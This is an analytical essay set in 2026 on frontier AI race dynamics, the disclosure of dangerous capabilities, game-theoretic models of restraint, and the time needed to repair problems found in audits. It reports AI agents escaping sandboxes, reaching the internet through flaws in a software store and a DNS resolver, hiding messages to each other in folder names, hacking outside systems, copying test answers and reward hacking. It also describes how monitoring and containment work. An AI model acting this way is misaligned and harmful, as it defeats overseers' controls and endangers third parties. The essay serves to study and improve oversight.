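The best-documented Chinese case is Moonshot, a Beijing company that publishes the parameters of its Kimi models. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the American standards agency NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes. The study found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. Moonshot published the model's parameters on 27 July, according to Forkast.

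The same assessment partly supports Moonshot's decision to publish K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, NIST reported. Publishing the weaker model added less danger, although anybody could now run it without supervision.

In August K3 had an incident of its own. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Frontier Security, an American company, said the model had broken out of a test environment designed by the British institute, and that this showed a lack of cyber controls. K3 could still reach GitHub, a site for sharing code, and downloaded the answers from there. The British institute blamed the test's setup. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 stressed in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案* (2026) that K3 had attacked nobody. Moonshot declined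 to comment to the newspaper. It may have searched its own records, as Anthropic did, but it has not said so.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data for its next model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) put the decision in the context of growing fears that autonomous AI would make hacking easier. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found Moonshot's account unusually frank for a launch announcement, and noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it published the model's parameters, which it did in early November.

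Removing the material is a sensible safeguard for an open-weight model. Someone who has the parameters can train the model to stop refusing and run it without the developer's filters, but has to supply any knowledge it never acquired. The removal had only a modest effect, however. K3 had scored just 33%, so even the trimmed model was far better at hacking than its predecessor. K3's score is close to the 32% that the government institutes measured on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the two tests are comparable, the model Moonshot released in the autumn surpassed the July average of the leading American models, even after Moonshot had reduced its abilities.

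### How findings reach other developers

Anthropic learned of OpenAI's break-in from a public post, which is the fastest way to reach everyone. System cards, the reports that accompany new models, are more regular but easier to overlook. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, yet its own tests before release did not predict how badly Mythos 5 would behave. Government institutes see models from several companies and can pass on what they learn. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* encouraged other developers to work with these institutes and to share what they learned more widely.

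The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, has published a brief on biological evaluations whose shared definitions let one company understand what another's result means. The brief, written with experts from inside and outside the member companies, distinguishes automated benchmarks, attacks by human testers, and controlled studies of how much a model helps people. It also lists 18 published evaluations. But it covers only public material, and a company that has just found something dangerous may not want to publish it.

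O’Brien and colleagues designed their 2024 proposal for this situation. They adapted it from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before announcing it. For dangerous AI capabilities, the process would work as follows:

1. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers that a model has a dangerous capability.
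2. The finder reports it, voluntarily or under a legal duty, to a coordinator inside the US government.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, mainly government agencies responsible for the risk in question.
4. The defenders study the capability and prepare, for example by repairing weak points in critical infrastructure, perhaps with the help of the model itself.
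5. The public learns of the capability later, once the defenders have had as much time as possible.

Other AI companies could take part as defenders, and O'Brien and colleagues suggested the Frontier Model Forum as one body that could develop common terms for the reports. A vague definition of "dangerous" would lead cautious companies to report too much, and companies worried about their legal position to report too little. The proposal suits a new hacking ability better than a fault like the one at Irregular, which several developers shared and could repair in days. Delay in that case would mostly have left their models connected to the internet.

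One objection to publishing audit findings is that rivals learn from them what is possible. A company that hears that a competitor's model can break into hardened systems may put more effort into building one that can too. The worry has some force, but developers already advertise high scores when they launch a model, so an audit usually adds little. A rival would gain far more from the training data or the method, which a developer can withhold. A rival that hears about a leaky test environment can fix any similar leak in its own, but learns hardly anything it could sell.

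A model's answers may spread its abilities more directly than a published finding does, because developers can train one model on the output of another, which is called distillation. The Decoder suggested that K3 may have lagged in hacking because American models block the answers it would have needed to learn from. That is conjecture, and the lag did not last long if Moonshot's score of 90.5% about three months later is comparable.

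### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that good practice spreads through competition, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". His main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

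Some evidence beyond his own account supports this. His essay of 12 September committed Anthropic to permanent embedded evaluators, and Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Altman then committed OpenAI to the same step. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction but said the details had to be worked out. Staff at several companies also seem to care about safety. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

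An obvious objection is that this argument benefits the leader of the race. Amodei says the effect is stronger for a company in front, which gives Anthropic an ethical reason to want to be ahead, as its investors already do. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But he is judging his own company's record, and his evidence about hiring consists of anecdotes that outsiders can't check.

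Anthropic's history also counts against the stronger version of the argument. Rivals published safety policies after Anthropic's, partly because governments had asked for them. But Attack of the Fanboy reported that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said competitors were "blazing ahead". Customers were spending heavily on Astra that September, soon after OpenAI had rated it Critical for hacking. They may have trusted OpenAI's safeguards or wanted the most capable model.

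Most of the practices that spread in 2026, such as better sandboxes, monitoring and outside reviewers, let a company keep training and selling. Nolan described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave. Such competition can raise standards, but it gives a company little reason to halt for long unless it expects its rivals to stop too.

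## When does holding back pay?

The usual argument against holding back is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied it to AI. Everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but a developer that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

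The table shows the dilemma for two companies. The profits are invented, and only their order matters.

| The company | Its rival | Company's profit if racing is harmless | Company's expected profit if any racing carries a 40% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2.4 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1.2 |
| Holds back | Races | 1 | 0.6 |

If racing is harmless, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both companies race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

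The last column adds the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both companies' profits. Racing against a restrained rival now brings only 2.4, so each company prefers to hold back as long as the other does. It still prefers to race if the other races. The companies could therefore settle into either both holding back or both racing, depending on what they expect of each other. With these numbers, holding back together becomes stable once the risk of disaster passes 25%.

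Some executives describe their position this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such answers are easy to give, but they fit the last column better than the third.

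The table still leaves out time. Real companies can watch each other, change speed and respond to what they see.

### A race against a rising safety level

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, built a model in September that includes both the shared disaster and the chance to react. It has two companies and works as follows:

- Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past progress.
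- A safety level, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.
- A company with capability A₁ earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₂ is its rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together.
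- As long as neither company's capability is above the safety level, there is no risk. Once the more advanced company passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. The risk may grow as that company moves further ahead of safety.
- Both companies discount future profits at rate r, so a higher r means less patience.

The companies in this model care only about profit. If they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to others, they would hold back more readily.

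Pacing here means advancing at speed g, in step with the safety level. To compare it with racing, Fudenberg and Koh summarize the changing danger in one number, the "effective hazard". This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing, starting from the safety level, worth as much as it is under the real, changing risk. It gives more weight to dangers that come soon, because the companies discount later profits.

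Whether holding back is stable, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its own behaviour, depends on where the effective hazard lies:

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both companies race; they can't keep pacing together |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing at all times is no longer stable |

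If both companies race instead of pacing, each gains capability faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). This is the lower cutoff. When the hazard is below it, racing makes both companies better off even after allowing for the disaster. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the extra growth one company gets from racing when its rival's course is fixed. It is higher because a company that races alone gets the full benefit of its own progress without the damage from its rival racing too. The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so the more each company's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of hazards over which they can get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid.

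Companies have more reason to pace themselves when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher or they are more patient. Patience matters because the worst risks of a race often come late, after the companies have moved far beyond the safety level.

### What a leader gains by slowing down

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. They set the risk so that the effective hazard is 0.9. At a constant rate of 0.9, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time would be about 59%. One unit is the time a racing company takes to multiply its profit by about 7.4 if its rival stands still, so it has no fixed length in months.

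The leader starts with a capability of 0.20, exactly at the safety level, and its rival starts with 0.10. If both race from the start, the leader's expected future profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit it currently earns. If the leader instead slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time and goes on racing, so the leader starts racing again. Slowing down lowers the value to 0.3396, because the leader loses its lead in exchange for only a short period of safety.

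The result reverses if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. By our calculation from the paper's formulas, slowing down is then worth about 0.370 to the leader, or 7% more than racing. If the rival never stops racing, slowing down leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off, even though the danger and the leader's first move are the same.

That behaviour doesn't require goodwill. Fudenberg and Koh show that each company can pace for as long as the other does, and race forever once either departs from pacing. This threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. The threat can sustain permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much to both companies as racing.

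Restraint also has to come early enough. A model that is already above the safety level remains dangerous during a pause, while its owner gives up growth. If safety is too far behind, the companies do better to keep racing, even though a disaster becomes likely. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, we calculate that two equally capable companies would pause only if they were less than about 0.06 units of capability above the safety level. At that limit, safety would catch up in about 0.12 units of time, which is the longest wait either company would accept.

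### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each company sees everything its rival does. But a real developer may use a model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between a model's development and its release. During this lag, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns nothing and poses no risk.

A company that secretly speeds up gains an advantage until its rival finds out and starts racing too. If that takes time L, the cheater builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close because neither company can go faster than 1. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more advantageous.

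When the hazard lies between the cutoffs, there is a longest lag, L*, at which pacing can survive. Fudenberg and Koh give a general formula for L* but no numerical example, so the figures here are our own calculation. Take the same α, β, r and g, and a constant hazard h of 0.9. This is simpler than the risk in the earlier example, which rises with distance from safety. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The value of cheating, B, is

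B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(r − α + β + h), where k = r − α + βg + h.

The first term covers the time before the rival finds out, and the second covers the race that follows. Here k is 2.4, and the last denominator is 2.9.

| Lag before the rival finds out | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.4 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.4 |

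L* is therefore about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a company racing against a rival that stood still would more than triple its profit, so the companies in this example can tolerate quite a long lag. But at a lag of 1, each would cheat, although both would be better off if neither did.

The lag makes no difference outside the middle range. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the companies can't sustain pacing however short the lag. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at any lag, because racing ahead of safety is too dangerous to be worth it even in secret.

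Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. The break-in at Hugging Face shows a weakness in this part of their analysis, because the agent that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a company that races in secret takes on the risk before it earns anything from the model. Cheating would then be less profitable than their formula suggests, but a company that cheated anyway would endanger everyone sooner.

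### An audit finding as news

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard from the start. Real developers learn about it partly from audits, so it makes sense to treat a bad finding as news that raises their estimate of the hazard. This is an interpretation of the model, not one of its results.

Suppose both companies in the example at first believe the hazard is 0.4. They race, which is the best choice if they care only about profit. If a finding raises their estimate to 0.9, pacing becomes possible, but racing also remains stable, so a company that expects its rival to keep racing despite the news should do the same. Perpetual racing becomes unstable only if the estimate rises above 1. The leader would then gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never did. A follower that slowed down alone would gain no safety, because the risk depends on the more advanced company.

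Companies can also hold back together despite more secrecy when the news is worse. The same calculation gives an L* of 0.61 units of time when the believed hazard is 0.9, but only about 0.09 when it is 0.6. So after a mildly worrying finding, companies could hold back together only if they saw each other's progress almost at once.

But an audit can also show that safety is much further behind than the companies thought. In the model, this can have the opposite effect, because a company far above the safety level may decide that waiting is hopeless. The same test result could support either reading. If models keep escaping from sandboxes, for example, a company might conclude that each further step is more dangerous, or that it passed the safe level long ago.

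The rival also has to learn of the finding and believe it. If the company that ran the audit puts the hazard at 0.9 and its rival still puts it at 0.4, the rival will race, and the first company's best response is to race too. Keeping a finding private can therefore prevent the restraint it should produce.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses how publishing a safety warning can lead a rival to speed up. A warning confirms that a danger exists, which makes rushing ahead less attractive to the rival. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the warning is also evidence that the developer who issued it has made progress. In Ding's model, the rival speeds up if the commercial value of catching up outweighs the confirmed danger.

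In one of Ding's numerical examples, the rival would keep to its planned pace without any news, and would speed up only if it thought there was at least a 60% chance that the other developer had reached an important milestone. Among developers with a dangerous finding, 70% have reached it. Developers that have reached the milestone also have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, and the rival takes this into account when it reads a warning. It speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If developers can also report confidentially to the people who would repair the damage, that figure falls to about 8%, and the accident risk falls too.

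The percentages depend on invented inputs, but Ding also proves a more general result. If a developer issues warnings only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even when some of them make the rival speed up. The developer would not otherwise accept the disadvantage of issuing them. If it also gets publicity or a subsidy for each warning, its warnings may not reduce the risk. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If he was right about the motive, Ding's result doesn't apply to the announcement.

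### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

An older model gives a reason to be wary of openness in general. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so cutting safety helps it win. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

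Two quantities determine how much the teams cut safety. The first is μ, the range of possible capabilities. When μ is large, skill matters more than taking risks. The second is "enmity", which is how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins. The table gives the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

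| What each team knows | μ = 2, enmity 1 | μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand, because cutting safety then improves a team's chance of winning only a little and may make a win end in disaster. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. Sharing information between the teams can be safer than leaving each with only its own, but only when enmity is low and skill matters little.

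Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing about rivals can raise the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps companies hold back. The main reason for the difference is that Armstrong's teams choose once and never see what the others chose, so a team can use information about its rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep making choices, so each can reward a rival's restraint and respond when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh wrote in July that questions of observation and coordination over time don't arise in a one-off race.

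The models also differ in what rivals learn about each other. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies also learn whether a rival has sped up. Real disclosures often reveal both kinds of information. A company that announces a halt because its new model is too good at hacking tells its rivals that it has slowed down and that it is ahead. Either model can be right about the effect of such an announcement. It is more likely to encourage restraint if rivals can check that the halt is real and expect to deal with the same company again, and haste if they think a single winner will soon take everything.

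### More than two companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies instead of two. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capabilities research. Every company's research adds to the danger, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a large commercial prize.

Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, enough to make up for getting their profits later. A company acting alone would need a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, partly because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, but mostly because delay would help its rivals win the prize. The required reduction rises with the number of competitors, from 0.050 with two companies to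 0.106 with four.

In the main scenario, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals also cut the share of compute they devote to research, from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, achieving about 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring.

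These numbers are illustrative and shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries a 25% risk, which the common rule cuts to about 4%. The companies in Gan's model can't change course in response to one another, so it lacks the threat of retaliation that supports pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan is therefore probably too pessimistic about restraint that rivals can see. But retaliation is harder to target among several companies than between two. If one of three cheats, the other two can punish it only by starting a race that hurts them too.

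### Unknown dangers and distrust

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can measure the real safety level, but nobody can do that in practice. Their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, doesn't require this measurement. It assumes that disaster strikes when technology crosses some unknown threshold, that stopping is permanent, and that a company that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built. If each company sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. At that point, a company knows that its rival will see it stop and will then want to stop too. The same reasoning works for more than two companies. Companies can therefore hold back without knowing the exact danger, provided they agree on how likely a disaster is at each stage.

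If a company takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster also becomes a stable outcome, although the companies may still stop in time. If the news travels faster, each company would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

When companies distrust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse, even if a larger one would help. Each company may fear that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. If news of a stop travels faster, each loses less by waiting for proof that the other is reasonable, but if both wait, neither stops. Suppose each company sees only a 10% chance that its rival is reasonable. With the values Fudenberg and Koh use for their graphs, the companies can still stop together at once if news of a stop takes two units of time on average. If it takes 1.25 units, they can't, and they race to disaster.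 Below about 0.83 units, never stopping is no longer stable, because a company that stops first can count on a reasonable rival to follow quickly.

The halts of 2026 were mostly reversible, so the September model fits them better. A company that can restart next week risks less by stopping first, but its rival has less reason to believe the stop will last.

### Do people respond to the danger or to the rival?

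All these models assume that companies calculate the risk correctly and agree about it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by analysing the choices of 338 participants. They played in pairs and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

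Players took no fewer risks at 90% than at 60%. Their general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after the other player had done so. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but that result is less secure because it was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

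If executives behave like these players, a frightening audit result will affect their decisions less than the models imply, and seeing a rival speed up or slow down will affect them more. The middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the outcome depends on expectations, would then matter more than its cutoffs suggest. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks. In the models, the main reason for restraint is to avoid a disaster that would hurt both players, and the experiment had no such disaster.

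### Safety that doesn't advance by itself

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety level rises while the companies wait, without requiring any resources. In practice, a developer must assign people and compute to the work, and some of that work may need access to the most advanced models. Anthropic gave this as a reason not to pause alone.

The assumption matters a great deal. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and g = 0.5, both racing and pacing are stable in the example. If safety work slows so much that g falls to 0.05, the lower cutoff rises to 0.95 and the companies can no longer sustain pacing, because staying safe would mean almost halting development and giving up too much profit. If safety work speeds up and g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs drop to 0.2 and 0.4, and a leader does better by pacing even when its rival is racing. A halt therefore does more to make restraint worthwhile if the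 developer moves staff and compute to safety than if it merely waits.

Gan finds that if all three companies raise the share of compute they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the race falls from 75% to about 54%. But the companies also raise the share they devote to capabilities from 50% to 75%, because each month of delay now removes less danger. Under a common rule on research, the same share for safety would bring the risk down to about 4%.

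## How much time does it take to repair what an audit finds?

A developer that stops alone can stay ahead only if it finishes the repair before its rivals catch up. Someone first has to recognise the fault and find its cause. The developer then changes the model's safeguards or training, retrains it if necessary, and tests it again. If the new test goes badly, the developer has to look for the cause again. OpenAI went through this cycle more than once in 2026 and published enough dates to show where much of the time went.

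### Recognising a fault and finding its cause

The first sign of the trouble that led to the Hugging Face break-in came on 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report. An agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to break through Artifactory, the company's software store, to get to the internet. It failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed at about that time. The company did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, nearly eight weeks later.

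Staff seem to have spent only a few days of those eight weeks investigating. For the rest, people in different parts of the company each had some of the evidence. A developer can therefore make this step much shorter without any scientific advance, by monitoring its agents and making sure that warnings reach someone who can put them together.

Confirming a dangerous capability takes time for a different reason, because the model has to demonstrate it. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and took another 25 days to confirm that level. More testers might have shortened that somewhat, but Astra worked for a total of 41 hours in the browser trial, and a second team of experts would not have made it work faster. A developer can start on the safeguards before the capability is confirmed, as OpenAI did.

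OpenAI's first repair failed because it fixed one flaw without changing whatever made the agents look for flaws. The company patched Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were reaching the internet again through a different flaw, and leaving each other messages in folder names instead of files. The research model had been training while the earlier message board and internet route were open, so it may have learned that they were worth looking for.

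A fuller explanation took much longer, with OpenAI publishing its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after it recognised the attack. The security company CrowdStrike helped with the report, as did METR and Redwood Research. It discusses several contributing factors, including the models' tendency to earn reward in unintended ways and the persistence that also makes them useful. AI reviewers can make reading transcripts much faster, but to find out which of several plausible causes matters most, researchers may have to change one thing at a time and train again.

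### Safeguards, retraining and new tests

Changing a model's surroundings is sometimes quicker than changing the model, but it can still take weeks. After the break-in, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model's output might compromise. It arranged its network so that one compromised job or service should not be enough to open a route to the internet, and it removed vulnerable services that many jobs had shared. Engineers then had to check the jobs individually and move many of them to the new environments. Four weeks after the break-in came to light, many were still waiting. More engineers could probably have moved them faster.

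In the new monitoring system, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. Under the 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, an agent might therefore carry on for about an hour in total, far less than the 23 days between the alarm on 27 June and the discovery on 20 July.

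OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, and reinforcement learning requires a lot of it. If a developer had a fixed number of computers and used them only for monitored inference, the monitoring would stretch six weeks of work to a little over seven. The real slowdown is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything, but it is unclear how much smaller. The company did not say what share of its total compute it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. Unlike a halt, the monitoring will keep taking up compute for as long as the company uses it.

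Repair time depends on which stage of training caused the fault. A developer can change a filter without retraining the model. If a flawed grader has trained the model to cheat, the developer has to correct the grader and repeat at least some of the reinforcement learning. Repairing a fault from pretraining may have to wait for the next model, which is one reason to delay a pretraining run before it starts, as Anthropic did in November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved staff from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to safety work, so it also took people away from building the next model.

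OpenAI's best results probably owe much to work that began before the break-in. Astra did not attack the decoy, which GPT-5.6 Sol had often attacked, and in another test it never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions. OpenAI credits "several long-running alignment workstreams", including changes to pretraining and more careful grading. So a company that discovered the same fault today could not count on fixing it in six weeks.

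More compute speeds up testing when the testers are looking for holes. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment before it resumed frontier training in October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI's agents had done all of these things in July, when the company was not looking for them.

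Other faults appear only after a model has worked for a long time or alongside many copies of itself. For this reason, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90 as models improve. During this period, a developer could use the new version internally only for safety tests. In an emergency, an auditor could release a version early to deal with a specific incident. Without this exception, a fixed wait could delay a repair, for example when a faulty model is already doing damage and the developer has just trained a corrected one.

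### Does a repair last?

OpenAI's July patch lasted a day, and the repair it announced on 18 August lasted about a month. On 20 September, an agent being tested on a search for information sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. It did this through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient, and OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network controls.

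This incident was much smaller than the one in July. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, so the August design may have been sound but poorly implemented. Even so, the new rules were supposed to stop an agent from reaching the internet through a single weak point. The full extent of the failure is also uncertain. Kahn reports that Transluce, a research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

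OpenAI then again stopped training its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system with further attacks of its own. On 23 October, about four weeks after disclosing the halt, it announced that it was resuming. By then it had built offline environments for its models. OpenAI had needed three attempts to get this far with containment, which is the easier kind of repair because engineers can inspect a network and list its connections.

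A model's habits are harder to inspect, but Anthropic and its collaborators have some encouraging results on faults that researchers can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers and reduced ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If the same approach works on frontier models, it could greatly shorten the search for a remedy. It would help much less with recognising a new fault, because the agents needed a way to measure each fault they reduced.

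*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) shows why a good score after retraining can mislead. Training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

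So some repairs carry over to very different situations, but the obvious one may not. In December, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since Lindsey was describing how such training usually goes and some methods can still succeed.

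OpenAI's record fits the cautious view. Astra left the company's decoy alone but attacked outsiders in some of the British institute's runs, and GPT-6.1 Astra then behaved worse than its predecessor. Every round takes longer because the developer has to check whether a repair worked with a test it did not use while making the repair, and has to test again when it trains the next version.

### Repairs compared with leads

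The table compares the time that developers took over repairs in 2026 with the time that Amodei has asked for.

| Time | What it covers | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | OpenAI's first repair of Artifactory, July | Agents got around it the day after testing resumed |
| Two weeks | OpenAI's halt in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, July–August | Better isolation and monitoring, but another escape in September |
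| Three weeks | From OpenAI's first warning about Astra to the restart of its largest training run, August | The run restarted under stricter rules |
| About four weeks | OpenAI's second halt, September–October | Offline environments, which its own models had attacked |
| At least six weeks | Anthropic's delay of pretraining, November–January | Still under way in early December |
| At most seven weeks | From the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra | A model that cheated in only 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs |
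| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposed wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | A proposal |
| "An extra year or two" | Time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | A hope |

The seven weeks for GPT-6.2 are the closest thing to a measurement of how long it takes to repair a frontier model's behaviour, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models for more than three of those weeks, so it may have retrained GPT-6.2 very quickly, started before the cancellation, or exempted this model from the halt. Gray Swan's test also differs from the two that GPT-6.1 had failed.

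Leads are harder to measure than repairs, because a developer's best model is often unreleased. Progress in hacking ability is consistent with Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By 1 September, OpenAI had reported a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, so Mythos Preview cannot have scored higher. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on that test therefore lasted less than five months, and perhaps much less.

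Moonshot's Kimi models allow a rough estimate of how far Chinese developers trail American ones, and how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If the hacking test that Moonshot reported in October is comparable with ExploitBench, the company took about 13 weeks to pass the July average of the leading American models. The real gap could be longer, since the American models had reached that level before anyone averaged their scores, or shorter, since Moonshot must have finished its model before announcing it. The estimate also covers only one skill. Before it released Astra, OpenAI likewise wrote that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match its own at finding and exploiting security weaknesses.

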